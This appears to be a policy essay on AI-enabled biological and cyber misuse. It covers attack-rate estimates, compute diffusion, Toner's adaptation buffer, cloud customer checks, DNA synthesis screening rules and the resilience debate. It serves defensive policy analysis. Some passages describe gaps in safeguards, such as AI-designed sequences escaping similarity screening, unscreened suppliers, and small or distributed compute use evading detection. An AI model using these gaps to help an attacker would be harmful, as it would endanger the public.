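### How many people want to start an epidemic

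Very few people have tried to kill large numbers with a disease. Biological attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and none of the attackers successfully used a contagious agent. One database lists 13 cases of people seeking biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Righetti estimates from case studies that about two people with science degrees in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one. He converts this into a rate of 0.01 per million people per year.

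He also compares epidemic terrorism with attempts to assassinate American presidents, which he puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million people per year. That denominator is hard to justify, because the 32 attempts date from the end of the Second World War onwards, and the American population has lived well over ten billion person-years since then. Unless he means a much narrower group, the rate is closer to 0.002 per million, and the comparison no longer supports a rate above 0.01.

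Official records probably miss many attempts, however. Americans have been involved in only about eight publicly known incidents with the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If records of epidemic plots are equally incomplete, the true rate could be 30 times the recorded one. His choice of 0.03 per million for people with a bachelor's degree is therefore defensible, but the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

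His rates imply that two or three of the 220 million people in the model spend at least a month each year trying to make such a weapon, and that almost all of them fail. A rate of 0.03 per million a year adds up to slightly more than one person in a million over a 45-year working life. This is close to Bostrom's guess about the share of people who would destroy civilisation if they could, although neither figure is based on much data.

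Most terrorists have good reasons not to use a contagious disease. They usually want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination gets it with much less work. A disease would also kill the people they claim to be fighting for. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. A loner may have fewer people to protect, and Righetti cites online communities whose members discuss using diseases and accept that these would kill indiscriminately. He says the beliefs of doomsday cults, violent environmentalists and people who think humans should stop having children could lead to such an attack.

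People who want to kill often fail. Only about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe, and 11% of those in the United States, kill anybody. In two studies, between a fifth and a quarter of lone attackers shared specific details of their plans with somebody. These findings support Amodei's view that motive and ability seldom go together, but they come mostly from attacks with guns and explosives. Biologists might be an exception, since they have a better chance than most people of making a biological weapon.

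### Groups, individuals and publicity

A group can pool its money and skills. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, which very few individuals could match. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody with a rare skill, but it has more people who might expose its plans. In one American study, an average of 1,900 days passed between lone attackers' first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups.

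Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member of a group has a 1% chance of having the necessary skill and a 2% chance of exposing the plot. A group of three has a 3% chance of including a skilled member and a 94% chance of staying secret, so it has both about 3% of the time. A group of 50 has a 39% chance of including a skilled member and a 36% chance of staying secret, so it has both about 14% of the time. If a model supplied the skill, each group would only need to stay secret, which the group of three would do 94% of the time, compared with 36% for the group of 50. Widely available expertise could therefore shift the danger towards individuals and very small groups, who are harder for the police to find.

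Publicity could change the number of attempts much faster than people can acquire laboratory skills. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and half of them involved people inspired by a group they had no connection with. One widely reported biological attack could have a similar effect. COVID-19 does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, so publicity about a disease may matter less than an example of somebody using one as a weapon.

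A rise in both motive and skill would be much worse than a rise in either alone. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the laboratory success rate of people with a bachelor's degree rises to 10%. They stay below 33,000 a year if the rate at which these people make attempts rises to one per million, about 33 times his estimate. If both rates rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A government that waits for evidence of greater interest in biological weapons may therefore act only after the risk has multiplied.

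### Why the largest spenders stay ahead

Cheaper computing also helps the companies and governments that might defend against these attackers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of the falling cost of training AI models. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that somebody spends on computing to train it:

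$$p = f_t(i)$$

As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the same amount of money pays for a better model. This is called the performance effect. There is also an access effect, which is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

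If training becomes ten times more efficient, a model that used to cost $100 million costs $10 million, and more companies can afford to build it. But a leading company that still spends $100 million can now build a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, so it stays ahead of the newcomers. Leading companies have also increased their spending. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

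The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one is hardly more useful, and small developers can catch up. Some harmful tasks probably have a similar ceiling. Once a model can correctly explain how to make a known virus, a more capable one adds little to the explanation.

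Publishing a model's weights lets others use it without paying to train it. Their lag behind the leaders then depends less on training costs than on how soon a developer releases a comparable open-weight model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that restricting the spread of AI becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it also prevents beneficial uses. The paper recommends that societies put more effort into reducing the harm that widely available AI can do.

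### The time between discovery and wide availability

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and Toner proposes that they use the time to strengthen society against it.

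Toner is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. She agrees that such people exist and that AI could help them, but thinks permanent restrictions would fail. Governments can keep track of the few companies training the most advanced models, because that training always takes enormous amounts of computing power. But the level of ability a model needs to help a novice make a particular virus stays the same, and reaching it takes less computing power every year. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everybody who owned a large enough plot of land.

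A buffer can start earlier if researchers recognise an ability sooner, and last longer if developers delay releasing the weights. For biology, Toner suggests using the time to improve disease monitoring, develop treatments that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and check who is buying certain materials and services. For computer security, she suggests planning how to recover from large attacks and helping companies that run essential services improve their defences. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

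The buffer can be longer for abilities that are expensive to use. If an attack first costs $10 million in computing and becomes widely affordable at $1,000, the price has to fall 10,000-fold. That takes four years if the price falls tenfold each year, and nearly six if it falls fivefold. But when GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network, a typical run cost only $168, which many people could already afford. OpenAI's control of the weights and its safeguards on the hosted model delay the spread of that ability instead. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind in hacking, so this delay could be short.

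Half a year is long enough to fix software flaws that the new models have found, if organisations install the fixes, but much too short to replace old control systems in every power station or build new vaccine factories. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if several dangerous abilities appear at once. It could also end suddenly if somebody finds a way to greatly improve the hacking ability of models that people have already downloaded. She argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known viruses.

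### When one success is enough

A lead protects people best when defenders can use it before an attack and keep using it, as in software security and fraud detection. Pilz and colleagues add that even when models near a performance ceiling, large companies can run more copies of their models than attackers can.

Defenders have less of an advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very good model for predicting protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

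The number of attempts also determines whether a defence is good enough. If a defence stops 99% of competent attempts at a $10,000 fraud, it prevents 99% of the losses, however many people try. But if a disease can spread around the world from a single release, the risk depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which rises with the number of attempts. With one competent attempt every 18 years, as in Righetti's AI scenario, a defence that stops 99% of them would fail about once in 1,800 years. With 100 competent attempts a year, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in the first year.

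## Whether a defence can watch the scarce resources instead of every user

Defenders can also stop an attempt before it starts if the attacker has to buy something from a company that can refuse to sell it. Governments have long taken a similar approach to nuclear weapons, guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium while letting anyone study physics. If every catastrophic use of a cheap AI model needed something equally scarce and visible, governments could oversee the companies that sell it without monitoring millions of ordinary users.

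### When a resource is worth watching

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that computing hardware suits oversight because few companies supply it, inspectors can detect and count it, and a supplier can deny it to a customer. Similar reasoning gives four conditions that any resource should meet:

- Few companies sell it, so a government can check them all.
- Purchases large enough to be dangerous stand out from the rest.
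- An attacker can't easily make it, steal it or use something else.
- Few innocent customers buy the same thing in the same way.

The last condition determines how many innocent people a check will catch. Suppose that a share *b* of customers are attackers, and that the check flags a share *s* of the attackers and a share *f* of everybody else. The chance that a flagged customer is an attacker is

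$$P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

In an invented example, a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are attackers. A check that flags 90% of attackers and 5% of other customers would flag nine attackers and about 50,000 innocent customers, too many to investigate. If only 200 customers bought the scarce resource in dangerous quantities, the same check applied to that group would flag about ten innocent customers, and an investigator could telephone each of them.

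Plutonium meets all four conditions, and a single answer from a chatbot meets none. Computing power and made-to-order DNA fall somewhere in between.

### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues want companies that rent out computing power to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in efforts to prevent money laundering. The companies would keep models secure, record who uses how much hardware, verify what customers tell them, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper draws partly on six interviews with such companies. The table summarises the paper's account of the information these companies hold.

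| Information | Do the companies have it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Electricity use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
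| The customer's programs, data and text | Not normally | No need to |

A company can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use to get the most computation a customer could have done. It can probably also tell whether a very large customer is training a model or running one, because training keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanges little data with the outside internet.

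Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software used readings of this kind to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They caution that researchers mostly produced the test data themselves, in tidier conditions than those in a real data centre, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A cloud company can't normally see which model a customer is running or what the model writes, so it can't tell somebody asking a private model about weapons from somebody asking it about tax law. Special hardware, still under development, may one day let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest.

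Heim and colleagues propose checking only customers who use enough hardware to develop or run the most advanced AI on a large scale. These customers are few, so the company serving them could look closely at each one, including who ultimately owns it.

### One server compared with thousands of chips

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, their other assumptions give about 38,000 chips, but either number would stand out. At the November 2026 rental price given earlier, 60,000 chips would cost about $310 million. A server with eight H100s would cost about $41,000 over the same period but, at the rate of work implied by the 38,000-chip figure, would need more than 1,100 years to reach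 the threshold.

One server fails two of the conditions because the purchase doesn't stand out and many innocent customers, including software companies, universities and hospitals, have reason to make it. Puri warns that export controls strict enough to stop the criminal campaigns he describes would also hurt chip makers and international research.

High-labour attacks are easier to detect, but only when they are very large. On the earlier estimates, a million copies would need between 25,000 and 160,000 chips, and a supplier would notice a new customer who wanted that many. An operation with 700 copies might need between 24 and 336 chips, which is a normal order from a growing AI company.

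Cloud checks would therefore work best against attacks that hardly anyone except governments and very large companies can afford. Those customers are also the most likely to own their chips rather than rent them. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to companies that use their own data centres, but a government is unlikely to report itself. Cloud companies also cannot see work done on stolen or privately owned hardware, including models that run on a home computer. They could see work spread over several of them only if they shared their records.

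### The rules on renting computing power

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to tell the government when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI. The rule does not appear to have taken effect since.

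A different American rule came into force on 19 November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

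The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An eight-chip server has about 1% of that computing power, and the highest estimate for 700 copies is less than half of it. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so dividing the work between buildings does not avoid it, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

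The rule deals with rivalry between states and was not meant to stop terrorists. It depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered, so an American sect that rented an American server would be unaffected. It may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency behind it had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it this authority. As of late 2026, no American rule seems to require cloud companies to check their ordinary customers for catastrophic misuse of AI.

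### DNA made to order

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make sequences to order. Jason Gammack, an executive at one of these suppliers, describes the usual checks in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.

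DNA meets the conditions much better than computing power does. The supplier has to know a sequence to make it, so it can judge an order by its content as well as its size, and a small order can stand out as clearly as a large one. Few customers have any reason to order a sequence from a dangerous virus, and most of those who do presumably work for an institution that can vouch for them.

But suppliers have mostly run these checks voluntarily. Gammack calls this an honour system in which careful companies pay for screening and delay or refuse some orders, while a competitor that skips the checks may win the sale. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the industry, unusually, asks for regulation. The signatories include American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft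 AI.

The United States took a step towards compulsory screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people who receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, run orders above a minimum length through approved screening software, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

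The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals are not covered. Suppliers that also sell to federally funded researchers may decide to screen every customer, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. One, the Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Secretary of Commerce write binding rules. Neither had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

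The European Union is at an earlier stage. The European Commission has complained that national rules on screening products such as the DNA of dangerous pathogens are "divergent or absent". Its proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting throughout the Union, including for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The act was still a proposal in April (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In June, ministers agreed a negotiating position on an accompanying directive (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*), but the screening duties are in the main regulation. They are therefore very unlikely to bind anyone before 2027.

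Britain has relied on voluntary guidance that its government published in October 2024, and it seems to have had no binding requirement by late 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. But the November policy gives them that incentive only for customers with federal funding.

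### How much DNA screening can catch

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 of having more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers, and having 90% of them recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The 80% goal suggests that coverage is now lower. It counts companies rather than orders, so it doesn't show how much of the DNA on sale is screened.

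If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would have almost no chance of being caught. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want governments and companies to avoid disclosing which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. This secrecy helps only while most suppliers screen, and it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how well the system works.

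Even complete screening would leave other ways to get dangerous material. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new US policy on synthetic DNA, quotes American experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy does not address the many ways of altering existing DNA, and that its requirements do not cover benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back these machines but do not have to. Kevin Esvelt thinks some of the policy's key terms are vague, though he welcomes it and expects it to make misuse harder. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the standards agency responsible for testing the screening software will get the money it needs.

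The software also has to keep up with AI. Most of it looks for similarity to known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can help people design sequences that do the same harm but look little like anything in the database. Exploiting this takes considerable skill, at least for now, so the weakness probably matters less for a beginner trying to copy a known virus.

Customer checks do little against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer, would not have needed to order anything. In Righetti's estimate, biologists account for most of the present risk, and many of them could pass a customer check. With very good AI help, most of the risk would come from people with less training, who are less likely to have an institution's backing. DNA screening should therefore become more useful if AI spreads laboratory skill.

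Contract laboratories would be harder to oversee in this way. They sell many different services, and no database covers dangerous experiments as existing ones cover dangerous sequences. An experiment may also look harmless to someone who can't see the rest of the project. Still, a customer who needs several rounds of experiments has to answer the laboratory's questions more than once.

### Attacks that give suppliers nothing to watch

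Some attacks that take little labour also need little computing power and no unusual materials. NotPetya, which spread by itself, is the clearest example. Someone who made something similar with a downloaded model might buy nothing except electricity. Some people conclude that governments must either watch everybody, as in Bostrom's panopticon, or keep the models out of attackers' hands.

Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* makes a moderate case for restricting models, proposing that developers publish a model's weights only after showing that the release is safe enough. More capable models would face stricter requirements, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The paper also shows why this is difficult. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might create a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight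 R1 scored higher on general tests, and anybody could download it. Those tests did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but one developer's caution evidently does not bind other developers.

A restriction on models therefore lasts only until somebody willing to publish catches up, though it can lengthen the adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject both surveillance and restrictions on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, at the point where somebody tries to do harm. For example, a request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, because the harm depends on where the email goes and what it links to. Email services and web browsers have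 that information and can use it to block phishing.

They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who has powerful AI. Like Toner, they think nonproliferation is very hard to enforce as the cost of building models falls. They add that nonproliferation concentrates power in the few companies allowed to have powerful models, and leaves society exposed if the restriction fails at a single point. Better defences would help whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

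Their argument is strongest for software. A repaired flaw stays repaired for everybody who installs the patch, and the company that makes the program can find flaws with the same models that attackers use. But many organisations had not installed the relevant patch before the NotPetya attack. A rich bank can follow advice to fix flaws within hours, whereas a small supplier with two technicians may not manage it.

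The same approach is less reliable against a pandemic. Gronvall calls DNA screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural outbreak. These measures limit deaths after a disease starts to spread, but they rarely prevent all of them, and a new vaccine takes time to reach people.

Supplier checks and better defences also reinforce each other. In Righetti's scenario with strong AI help, the expected toll is 14,000 deaths a year. Suppose DNA screening prevented half of the attempts and better preparation halved the deaths in each epidemic (both figures are invented). Either measure alone would reduce the toll to 7,000, and the two together would reduce it to 3,500. Screening fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument quite well, since it acts on a physical step towards harm rather than on the model.

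### The objection that supplier checks are also a form of control

A company that must identify its customers, keep records on them and refuse some of them holds power over people who have done nothing wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, objected to the 2024 cloud proposal for this reason. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* points out that companies would have had to ask American users for proof that they were American, and keep details of each foreign user such as card numbers, internet addresses and the time of every visit. It also argues that parts of the proposal conflicted with an American law that stops companies from handing over such information without a subpoena or other legal process.

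These objections apply most strongly to rules that cover every customer. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of government overreach and would limit the checks to the few companies doing AI work on the largest scale. Screening a DNA order also reveals much less about a person than Bostrom's cameras and microphones would. But some of the burden still falls on innocent people, including researchers who wait longer for their orders. Small suppliers may find the checks harder to afford than large ones. Hopkins also lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the dangers.

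Toner's point about falling computing needs also applies to cloud checks, so a check that starts narrow may have to widen. To keep covering the same abilities, a government would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, until it was checking customers who rent a single server. DNA screening does not face the same pressure, because a better model does not shorten a dangerous virus's sequence. But cheaper benchtop machines could cause a similar problem by moving DNA production from a few large suppliers to thousands of small laboratories.
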